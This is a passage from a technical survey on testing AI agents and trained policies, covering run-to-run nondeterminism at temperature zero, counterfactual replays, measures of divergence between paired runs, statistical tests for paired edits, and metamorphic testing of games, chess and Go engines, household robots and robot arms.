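In practice, repeated runs differ even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems, repeating each configuration ten times. At temperature zero, one agent based on the model Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst repeat and 25.2% in its best. For another agent, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at temperature 1 and still only token 56 at temperature zero.

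In one pair, both runs tried to fix the same problem in Django, a web framework, and produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. If a tester had reworded the instructions for one of these runs, the difference in outcome would have looked like an effect of the wording.

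The cause lies largely in how companies serve models. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the token probabilities shift, so the problem also affects text sampled at higher temperatures, and fixing the sampling seed does not remove it.

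Software that always adds numbers in the same order can make repeated outputs identical down to the last bit, according to *Stochastic CHAOS*. That helps testers who run a model on their own machines. Those who use a company's service usually can't control these conditions, as Hydari and Iqbal note, so they need reruns without the edit.

### Borrowed histories and live services

Replays raise another problem when the recorded history was written by a different model or a tester. The model under test might not have searched the same files or phrased its plans the same way, so its next action could be a response to the unfamiliar history as well as to the edit. Comparing with an unedited replay of the same history removes any effect common to both versions, but the edit might still have a different effect in a history the model produced itself. The safest approach is to let the model produce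 its own history. If that rarely leads to the situation of interest, the tester can at least check the probability the model assigns to the recorded actions and report results for improbable histories separately.

Outside services are harder to control. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a seed can't keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a request from timing out. They recommend snapshots, recorded tool outputs or mocks (stand-ins for the real service). Recorded outputs work only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If the edited agent searches for something new, there is no recorded answer, so the tester needs a mock that can respond to any reasonable request. Tests should never send real messages or payments, because restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse them.

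Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, combine a replay of the agent's randomness with a simulator for everything else. Their agent configures a mobile phone network from written instructions. To estimate the result of a different instruction, they reuse the noise from the agent's original token choices and train a neural network to infer the phone network's conditions from the recorded results. They then run the new configuration in a simulator under those conditions. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the real system with the new instruction.

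That is a good result for a method that doesn't use the real system again, but the "real" network was a simulation, and the method's simulator was a simplified version of it. The true answers came from rerunning the network with the same seed. If a new configuration changed the number of random draws, even those reruns may not have reproduced the original run's random events.

### Comparing what actions mean

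Reusing the noise behind each token can also give a misleading counterfactual. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal, and options 1 and 3 would have been cautious. Because the agent picked "2" with the bear, a token-based method makes "2" more likely with the lion. It therefore predicts that the agent is more likely to face the lion, even though the agent hid from the bear.

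Their alternative first labels each action with its meaning in context, such as cautious or courageous. It infers the noise behind the observed meaning and uses that noise to predict the meaning of the agent's choice in the new scene. It then converts the prediction back into actions. Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the method predicts a cautious choice with probability 0.9. Options 1 and 3, the cautious ones, share the 0.9 in proportion to their original probabilities, which gives 0.54 and 0.36, and option 2 gets the remaining 0.1. The method needs only samples from the model, not access to its internals, though taking enough samples can require a lot of computation.

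Pona and colleagues tested it on short biographies by altering GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of counterfactual biographies, compared with 40% under the token method. When another language model, rather than the researchers, chose the categories, the rates were 12% and 38%.

These figures show that the method preserves the meaning it was designed to preserve, but not that its predictions are right, since nobody knows what the altered model would have written with the same luck. If an agent is cautious with bears and reckless with lions, carrying its caution over from the bear scene to the lion scene could hide the difference a tester is looking for. For most paired tests, it is enough to run the agent in the lion scene many times and count how often it takes each action.

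Labelling actions by meaning is useful even without the counterfactual method. Two coding agents that word their reasoning differently but run the same command haven't yet diverged in a way that affects the environment. In the Django example, the wording differed at token 94, but the divergence step was the first search command, where one agent searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory.

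## Measuring the difference between paired runs

Two runs can differ in their actions, the states they pass through and their results, and they can differ greatly in one of these but not at all in another. Runs also differ by chance, so a tester has to measure how much they differ in each way when nothing has been edited.

### Actions

Next-action disagreement is the share of saved situations in which the agent acts differently after the edit. A tester who can read the policy's action probabilities can instead add up the absolute changes in those probabilities and halve the total, which removes sampling noise. For example, if a robot goes forward with probability 0.90 beside a grey wall and 0.75 beside a blue one, and otherwise turns left, the result is 0.15.

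Next-action disagreement can be a good guide to how much whole runs differ. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compared eight language models by what each would do at points in the same recorded runs. The resulting distances had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the models' own complete runs. But the measure misses delayed responses to a change. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) found that rewording a question left agents' first actions stable but made their later reasoning drift further from the original than changing the layout or order did.

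The divergence step shows when two runs parted, but not whether the difference lasted or mattered. Other measures use every action. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs. If P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of action a in the two runs, and M(a) is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, measures how much the action frequencies of two runs differ. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the runs have no action in common. If one run is 80% forward moves and 20% turns, and the other is 60% forward moves and 40% turns, the divergence is 0.035. It ignores the order of actions.

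Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer one. If the blue-wall robot waits for one step and then repeats the grey-wall robot's nine actions, the edit distance is one insertion divided by ten actions, or 0.1, although the two runs could differ at every step if compared step by step.

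*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives an example where these measures disagree. One run books a hotel and then a flight, the other books the flight first, and both end with a confirmed trip. The divergence step is 1 and the edit distance is 2/3, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. Such differences in order are common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents repeat the types of action they take more consistently than the order in which they take them. Whether the order matters depends on the task. In this example, it would matter if the flight might sell out.

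### States and results

To compare the states visited, a tester can divide the number of distinct states that occur in both runs by the number that occur in either, and subtract the result from 1. The comparison has to leave out the edited feature. Otherwise, if the edit turned a wall blue, every state would count as different. The measure is correctly unaffected when the agent uses a different command with the same effect, but it also doesn't reflect how long the agent spent in each state.

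For coding agents, the tester can compare the final changes to the code. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, warns that a simple comparison scores two runs as a perfect match if neither submits any changes, so those pairs should be counted separately.

Recovery is the number of steps the edited run takes after divergence to return to a state on the unedited run's path. Zhang and Guo's cascade depth, a similar measure for text, counts the consecutive steps after the divergence that match no later step of the original run, so a brief detour scores low. With either measure, a good alternative route can count as a failure to recover.

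Loss in value counts only harmful changes, and the tester can often only estimate it from the returns of many branches.

For tasks that either succeed or fail, the tester can count how many pairs flip from success to failure and how many flip the other way. These counts don't capture changes in effort. In *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues had coding agents repair code that had been rewritten without changing what it did. On one benchmark, successful repairs cost 4% to 23% more after the rewriting, depending on the agent, even where the success rate barely changed. Flips are also rare when tasks are far too hard or too easy. Gonuguntla switched coding agents to a different language model partway through each of about 360 runs. The switch changed most of the later actions but only five outcomes, because the original agents solved at most 3% of the tasks.

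### Reruns without the edit

The same experiment shows why these measures need a baseline. Gonuguntla rebuilt each run at the 30% mark, then let either the original model or the other one continue. Changing the model is a larger intervention than most edits, but the comparison works the same way.

| Continuation | Diverged at all | Diverged at the first action | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unchanged | 95.5% | 35.2% | 0.67 |
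| Small model replaced by large | 100% | 73.9% | 0.94 |
| Large model, unchanged | 53.3% | 5.6% | 0.23 |
| Large model replaced by small | 97.8% | 76.7% | 0.90 |

The share of runs that diverged is almost useless for the small model, because 95.5% diverged even when nothing was changed. The share that diverged immediately is more informative. Both models ran at temperature zero, but they stored their numbers in different low-precision formats, which may explain why one was so much more repeatable than the other.

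Baselines from other agents are therefore a poor substitute for the tested agent's own. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at step 2 on half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for two other models.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), two identical attempts by a web-development agent at temperature zero also produced different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that, for single tool calls, at most 2.7% of items changed result in ten reruns.

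An apparent effect can disappear when it is compared with a baseline. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often models changed their answers when the options were reordered with how often they did so when the question was simply repeated. GPT-6 Luna was the only model that reliably changed its answers more often with reordering than with repetition.

The baseline should include reruns of the edited case as well. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p without the edit and q with it. Two independent unedited runs have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), two edited runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and one of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two expressions from the third leaves exactly

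(p − q)².

The formula also works for a choice between two actions. For the robot beside the wall, two unedited runs disagree 18% of the time, two edited runs 37.5%, and mixed pairs 30%. The average baseline is 27.75%, which leaves an excess of 2.25 percentage points, or 0.15². Using only the unedited baseline would overstate the excess as 12 points, and using only the edited one would make it negative.

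Rerunning the edited case also shows whether an edit led the agent to a different but consistent result or made its results less predictable. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) ran an AI data analyst five times in each condition. The edited runs disagreed with one another, so the edits had made the analysis less predictable.

Testers should interleave the edited and unedited runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) notes that changes to a website can accumulate between runs. If all the edited runs come last, this drift will look like an effect of the edit.

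### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester paints a wall blue in 200 different grids and runs the robot in each grid once before the change and once after. The robot's success rate falls from 80% to 74%.

| | Succeeds with blue wall | Fails with blue wall |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with grey wall | 140 | 20 |
| Fails with grey wall | 8 | 32 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 28 flips. If the paint has no effect in any grid, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 is about 0.036.

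An unpaired comparison of 160 successes with 148 gives a p-value of about 0.15. It treats the two groups as if they came from different grids, so differences in difficulty between grids count as noise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate is 0.9 to 11.1 percentage points with pairing and −2.2 to 14.2 without it.

If reruns without the paint flip 24 of 200 results, close to the rate in *WatchPoint*, then most of the 28 flips are probably chance, and the increase from 24 to 28 is not evidence that the paint had an effect. The direction of the flips is evidence, because chance flips should split about evenly between successes and failures, and 20 of the 28 were to failure. The tester still can't tell which of those 20 failures the paint caused.

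The McNemar test allows for chance flips, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that it does not show how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated. The rerun rate can be used to estimate that variation. If 12% of each version's results flip between reruns, the difference measured in repeats on the same grids has a standard deviation of √(0.12/200), or about 2.4 points. If the true drop is 6 points, most repeats will find a drop of between 1 and 11 points.

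### Ratios that hide changes

Many studies divide the edited score by the unedited one, which gives 74/80 = 0.925 here. If the paint had caused 20 failures and 20 new successes, the ratio would be 1, even though 40 results had changed.

Two runs can have similar total scores but differ on many individual items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) tested two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but one version correctly answered 9.1% of the questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 8.5% of the questions. Similar totals can also hide differences between reruns of the same unedited items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict on only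 11 of the 18.

Some scores, including the robustness scores of Rabanser and colleagues, cap the ratio at 1. A rise from 80% to 86% then scores the same as no change, although a robot that does better beside blue walls also fails an invariance test. Capping also makes chance look like harm, because unlucky results lower the score but lucky ones can't raise it above 1. With the noise in the example, a robot unaffected by the paint would average about 0.988.

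### Repeated runs of the same task

The p-value of 0.036 assumes 200 separate tasks. Suppose the tester instead ran 10 pairs in each of 20 grids. Pairs from the same grid tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With m pairs per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the variance of the average is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as for independent pairs. If ρ is 0.3, this factor is 3.7, and the 200 pairs carry as much information as 54 independent ones. The confidence interval for the 6-point drop then runs from about −4 to 16.

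Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates the standard error directly from the results. If d is the difference in score for one pair and d̄ the average difference over all n pairs, then

SE² = (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄), summed over all i and j in the same cluster, including i = j.

On the reading test DROP, where many questions share a passage, the correction tripled the standard error of a model's score.

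A simpler approach is to average the repeats and treat each task as one observation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations with three repeats on each of five tasks. Averaging left five paired differences and a t statistic of 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance. Paraphrases of one instruction form a cluster too, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

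### How many pairs to run

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, Miller's formula for the number of independent tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the edit's true effect across tasks, σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances due to chance in a single unedited run and a single edited run, and K is the number of pairs per task. Each chance variance is half the rerun flip rate, so both are 0.06 in the example. Subtracting both from the total variance of the paired differences, which is about 0.136, leaves about 0.016 for ω².

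Detecting a 6-point drop therefore takes about 300 grids with one pair each. The 200 pairs in the example had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. With five pairs per grid, 90 grids are enough, but that takes 450 pairs, so repeats make sense mainly when tasks are scarce. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Mahmud and colleagues show that when a program generates many random edits of the same task, it's most efficient to run each edited version once. With R runs of edited versions in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is (Kσ² + ν)/R, where σ² is the variance between versions and ν is the chance variance within them. This is smallest when K is 1.

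### Testing many edits

If a tester tries ten edits that have no effect, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. It stops at the first result above 0.05. If the blue wall's p-value of 0.036 were the smallest among ten edits, it would become 0.36.

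*GameEngineBench* (2026) reports 55 comparisons of coding agents. In one, the first agent solved 21 tasks that the second failed, and the second solved 8 that the first failed. The p-value for this difference is 0.024 before Holm's correction for multiple comparisons and 0.482 after it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a search for candidate faults that the tester will check again. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies either correction to every comparison, including those the user might not have reported. Trying several measures on the same edit creates the same problem, so the tester should choose the main measure beforehand.

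Testing each task separately also increases the number of tests. Mahmud and colleagues examined 432 combinations of task and agent, with 20 runs of each version. Only 14 of the 95% intervals excluded zero, while chance alone could produce about 22. With so few runs, they could detect only changes of about 25 points or more. These results do not show that any particular task is fragile, although averages over many tasks can still show an effect.

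### Evidence that an edit makes no difference

A non-significant result does not establish invariance, since a test with ten pairs would rarely detect a real difference. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses this procedure to compare translation scores, with a margin of 3 points out of 100.

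At the 5% level, the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose repainting the floor causes 13 new failures and 11 new successes in 200 pairs. The McNemar p-value is 0.84, but the interval runs from a 5-point fall in success rate to a 3-point rise. The result supports invariance within a margin of 6 points, but not within 3.

For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the tester needs about

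n = [(1.645 + 1.282) √f / m]²

pairs, where f is the share of pairs that flip and m is the margin. Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives only a 60% chance of passing, because the data have to rule out both a fall and a rise. With 12% of pairs flipping, a margin of 5 points needs about 410 pairs and a margin of 2 points about 2,570. The number grows if the true difference isn't zero. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

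Passing this test shows only that the average success rate barely changes. Suppose repainting the floor raises the robot's chance of success by 20 points in half the grids and lowers it by 20 points in the rest. The average change is zero, but the paint affects every grid. The expected flip rate between the two versions would exceed the rate between reruns of the same version, averaged over both versions, by 0.2², or 4 percentage points. That is about 8 extra flips in 200 pairs. Chance alone can move the count by that much, so the tester would need many more pairs to detect the excess.

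## Metamorphic testing of trained policies

A metamorphic test runs a policy on a source case and on an edited version of it, called the follow-up case, and compares the two runs. To test a simulated moon lander, for example, a program can pick a state partway through a descent, lower the ground to give the lander more time, and run the policy from both states with the same random seed. If the lander touches down safely on the high ground but crashes on the low ground, the crash was avoidable, because the policy's success on the high ground shows that the easier case was solvable. A well-trained policy passes most of these tests, so the program has to search for cases where the policy fails.

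### Searching for avoidable crashes

Eniser and colleagues built a search tool called π-fuzz and tried it on three games. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting other traffic. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and in BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling.

| Game | Policy's average return | Best possible return | Edit that makes the task easier | Faults found |
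|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | about 30 | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | 175 | 200 | Lower the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 302 | slightly over 300 | Smooth the ground | 13.3 |

The fault counts are averages over eight searches of up to 24 hours each. Each search builds a pool of test states and then tests them:

1. With probability 0.8, the program picks a state already in the pool. Otherwise it starts a new episode.
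2. It takes a random number of steps from there, at most 3 in Highway and 25 in the other games. The actions are usually random, but in a fifth of these walks the program draws them from the policy's own action probabilities.
3. It adds the state it reaches to the pool if that state is far enough from every other state there, measured by the differences between their variables.
4. When the pool is complete, it tries up to 500 edits of each state.

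If the policy fails from a pool state, the program makes the task harder, for example by adding a car at a safe distance, and reruns the policy with the same seed. If the policy succeeds on any harder version, the original failure counts as a fault. The table gives the results of this check. If the policy succeeds from a pool state, the program can instead make the task easier and count each failure as a fault. This second check found many more faults. A third, slower check compares the policy's chances of failure from the original and modified states, estimated from 50 runs of each.

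Highway is small enough to work out exactly which failures were avoidable. With one fixed seed per state, the pool contained 79.8 avoidable failures on average, and the first check found 71.2 of them. The slower check reported 553.2 faulty states, against a true total of 588.7. These numbers are much higher because the slower check uses many seeds, while the first check does not count any state where the policy happened to succeed on the one seed tried.

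Counting crashes alone would have been misleading because at least half of the crashes from pool states in LunarLander were unavoidable. Random actions can easily put the lander into a fall that no policy could stop. Eniser and colleagues also tried a rule that the policy should take the same first action in the easier state as in the harder one. In Highway, this rule found only 40.3 of the avoidable failures, since a policy can start with the same action and make its mistake later. Such rules can also raise false alarms when several actions are equally good. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* avoids this problem by judging performance instead of individual actions.

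The slower check can report faults that don't exist, because it compares estimates as if they were exact. Suppose 10% of runs end in an unavoidable crash, whether they start from a given state or from a supposedly harder version of it. If 50 runs from the original state produce five crashes, 50 independent runs from the harder version will produce four or fewer about 43% of the time. Over hundreds of comparisons, at least one harder version will almost certainly look safer by chance, and the program will report a fault. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical bounds on these estimates to future work. The fixed-seed checks avoid this problem only if adding a car doesn't change the random numbers that control the rest of the traffic.

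Fault counts also depend on how the program searches. In LunarLander, the count fell from 59.1 to 22.5 when the program stopped drawing actions from the policy. It rose to 336.2 when the program accepted states no matter how similar they were, but some of the faulty states were almost identical. Counts from different policies are comparable only if the searches were the same.

### Plans that cost too much

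A policy that reaches its goal can still waste effort. Eisenhut and colleagues tested for this in planning problems where every action has a known cost. Their policies were ASNets, neural networks that learn to solve problems of one type and can then handle instances of different sizes. They used only policies that solved every test problem from its starting state, because testing a very bad policy would reveal little.

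Their simplest method edits one variable of a state at a time and runs the policy on up to ten edited versions. Running an ASNet is slow, so a second method reuses earlier runs. For every state s that it has seen, it stores u(s), the cost of the cheapest plan known to exist from s. If t is easier than s by at least D(s, t), then

u(t) ≤ u(s) − D(s, t).

Suppose the policy solved s at a cost of 10 and t is easier by at least 3. Some plan from t must then have a cost of at most 7, so the policy has a fault if its plan from t has a cost of 9. The new bound on t may also lower the bounds on other states and reveal faults in states the program tested earlier.

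The table gives the percentage of tested states in which each method found a fault, for six of the nine problem types. "Search" is a planner that tries to improve the policy's plan, or to find one if the policy has none. "Combined" is the second method with its own short search and help from this planner.

| Problem type | Edited states | Stored bounds | Search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
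| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| MBlocks | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

These are percentages of all tested states, so a low number may mean that the policy has few faults or that the method misses them.

The gap in Gripper shows a limit of comparing a policy with itself. If a policy wastes two steps in every state, the numbers of steps it takes from different states are still consistent with one another, and only comparison with an outside solution reveals the waste. Testing just ten edited states also contributes to the gap. The advantage of stored bounds is speed. With a short search added, this method led for more than half an hour on three problem types before a slower search overtook it, so it is useful to a developer who wants to find some faults quickly.

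### When a harder task takes fewer steps

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated household robots for inefficient decisions. In one test, a robot reached a toilet in 367 steps, but took only 113 when given an intermediate goal on the way, a difference that a check for success alone would have missed.

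Their tool, NoD-DGMT, edits a successful task in four ways, none of which should lead to a shorter run:

- The robot first heads towards another object for a set number of steps, then continues to its goal.
- One of its actions is replaced by an irrelevant one, such as raising its arm, and it plans again from there.
- The goal becomes stricter, for example picking up a pillow instead of just finding it.
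- The furniture's material or the lighting changes.

For the first two edits, the edited run still solves the original task from the same start, so a shorter run is a better solution to that task. A run that picks up the pillow also finds it, so the same argument applies. After a cosmetic change, such as new lighting, a shorter route would have worked in the original room too, and a longer run shows that the second run was wasteful. Wu and colleagues' relation counts only shorter runs as evidence of a fault, so it misses this second kind.

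The tool found violations in 31.9% of tests on average, ranging from 18.7% to 67.2% across four planners and tasks of varying complexity. The robots completed these tasks, so success rates would not have revealed the violations.

How serious the waste is depends on what the robot could have known. A robot that has never seen the house may search the wrong rooms first through bad luck, and a detour may happen to take it past the right one. The shorter run then proves that a better route existed, but not that the robot should have found it. If the planner is random, rerunning the original task might also produce a shorter run, which would be equally good proof of waste. Testers should therefore check whether the edits find more violations than plain reruns.

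### Chess positions that should have the same value

Chess engines beat every human player, so people can't reliably judge an engine's evaluation of a single position. They can still recognise when two evaluations contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the engine Leela Chess Zero for such contradictions. Leela predicts the result of a game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

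The researchers used four relations. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value if there are no pawns and no castling. Swapping White's and Black's positions should not change the value for the player whose turn it is. Playing a forced move (the only legal one) should not change the predicted result, and neither should playing the engine's recommended move, since the prediction already assumes best play. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the two values differed by more than a given amount.

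| Relation | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but a single one can decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that let White force mate. After the move, its estimate of Black's chance was 0%.

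These results come from 400 search steps per position, and using eight times as many reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest contradictions. With 1,600 search steps, it raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. The share above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%, so the algorithm found fewer contradictions overall but more of the serious ones. The rotated boards were artificial positions without pawns, in which both players had the same four pieces. Such positions are rare in master games, so these rates don't predict how often Leela errs in play. The researchers also found violations of all four relations in Stockfish, another superhuman engine.

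The details of such relations are easy to get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (2025) describes a mirror test for language models that swaps the left and right sides of the board, which moves the king to a square from which it can't castle. The researchers had to remove castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs, so the two positions no longer had the same legal moves. They kept only pairs that Stockfish rated within 0.8 of a pawn of each other, with winning chances within 5 percentage points. A language model whose two ratings differ by less than that might therefore be right both times.

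### Meaningless stones in Go

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether irrelevant changes to a board could make Go programs choose losing moves. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and a stone inside settled territory usually achieves nothing. The researchers added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games and compared each program's moves before and after.

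KataGo, the strongest of the four programs tested, evaluated each position using 800 simulated continuations. An edit was acceptable if it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1. A move counted as losing if it lowered the winning chances by at least 0.5 on the edited board, when the program's move on the original board had lowered them by at most 0.15. The original move also had to remain good on the edited board, and the new move had to be bad on the original board.

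A game has about 600,000 possible edits on average, far too many for the slow judge to examine. For tests of a program's estimates, a simple inequality removes over 99% of them. Let v be the tested program's estimate, V the judge's, s the original board and s′ the edited one. A reportable error needs |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5, and an acceptable edit needs |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Together these imply

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4.

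The judge has already computed V(s), so one quick call to the tested program is enough to discard most edits.

When the programs chose moves with their neural networks alone, the search found a losing move in 92% to 97% of games, depending on the program. With 50 simulations per move, KataGo chose a losing move in 13 of 19 games (68%), and one added stone was enough in 4 of them. These figures count games in which at least one harmful edit exists. An arbitrary meaningless stone must cause a mistake far less often.

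Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases, and in the rest after discussion. They could confirm all the losing moves played by a network without search, but only 70% of those played by programs that searched ahead. The other 30% rely on evaluations by KataGo, which was itself being tested at weaker settings.

The added stones also changed the move history, which these programs receive along with the board, so a meaningless stone became the most recent move. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over the normal history and a reordered one, the share of games with a losing move fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Part of the weakness therefore came from relying on the last move, which a tester who looked only at the board would have missed.

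### Choosing a tolerance

Go programs either choose a losing move or they don't, but a steering angle can be slightly off without being wrong. In *DeepTest*, a 2018 tool for networks that steer cars from camera images, Tian, Pei and colleagues edited images by adding rain, fog or blur. They compared the predicted angle with a human driver's and reported a fault if

(predicted angle − human angle)² > λ × E,

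where E is the network's average squared error on unedited images and λ is a number that the tester chooses.

Suppose E is 4, so errors are typically about 2 degrees. If λ is 1, the test reports any error above 2 degrees, including many that the rain didn't cause. If λ is 10, the limit is 6.3 degrees, and the test misses a 6-degree error even if the rain caused all of it. If λ is 5, the limit is 4.5 degrees. No setting removes both false alarms and missed faults. Basing the limit on the network's own accuracy has another drawback, because a less accurate network gets a wider limit. If E were 36, a λ of 5 would allow errors of up to 13.4 degrees.

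Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, faced the same choice with whole movements. In simulation, they tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. The tasks were picking up an object, moving one object near another, and placing one object on or in another. The usual success checks use the objects' positions. To count as picked up, for example, an object must rise at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.

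Three of the five edits should leave the movement unchanged: replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object and slightly changing the brightness. Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the movement. Moving the target should change it roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Valle and colleagues measured the difference between two movements with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end.

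The researchers began with 1,864 runs that had passed the success check and applied all five edits to each, which gave 9,320 pairs.

| Distance threshold | Failed success check only | Violated relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures. The failures that only the success check found were mostly unfinished tasks. The metamorphic relations exposed more problems with how the robot moved, such as unstable grips, collisions and unnecessarily long paths, even when the object ended up in the right place.

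The number of violations is less informative, because the researchers set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the observed distances. When an edit should change nothing, roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs will exceed such thresholds however the robots behave. Over all five relations, the violation rates were 77%, 48% and 25%. It would be better to base the thresholds on the distances between unedited reruns and a judgement about how much deviation matters in the task.

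Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. But the researchers placed this object only 10 centimetres from the target, so some of these violations may reflect a careful robot reasonably changing its approach to avoid hitting it. The tests also started only from successful runs. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time fails a fifth of its reruns, so some edited runs would have failed even without the edit.

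### Relations that any policy satisfies

Software can do much of the work of running these tests. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that wraps the two functions most simulators provide, one that starts an episode and one that carries out a step. A tester can insert code at either point, for example to change the gravity or add noise to an altitude reading, and the tool records the runs. It works for one agent or several. The tester still has to choose a useful relation, and Gross and colleagues warn that many relations rarely reveal faults because they check something trivial or accept too wide a range of results.

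A bad policy can easily satisfy some relations. A robot that always moves forward passes every invariance test of its actions. A lander that crashes from every state passes every relaxation test, because it never succeeds on the harder version. As training improves this lander, the test will at first find more faults. Testers should therefore report the success rate alongside the violations.

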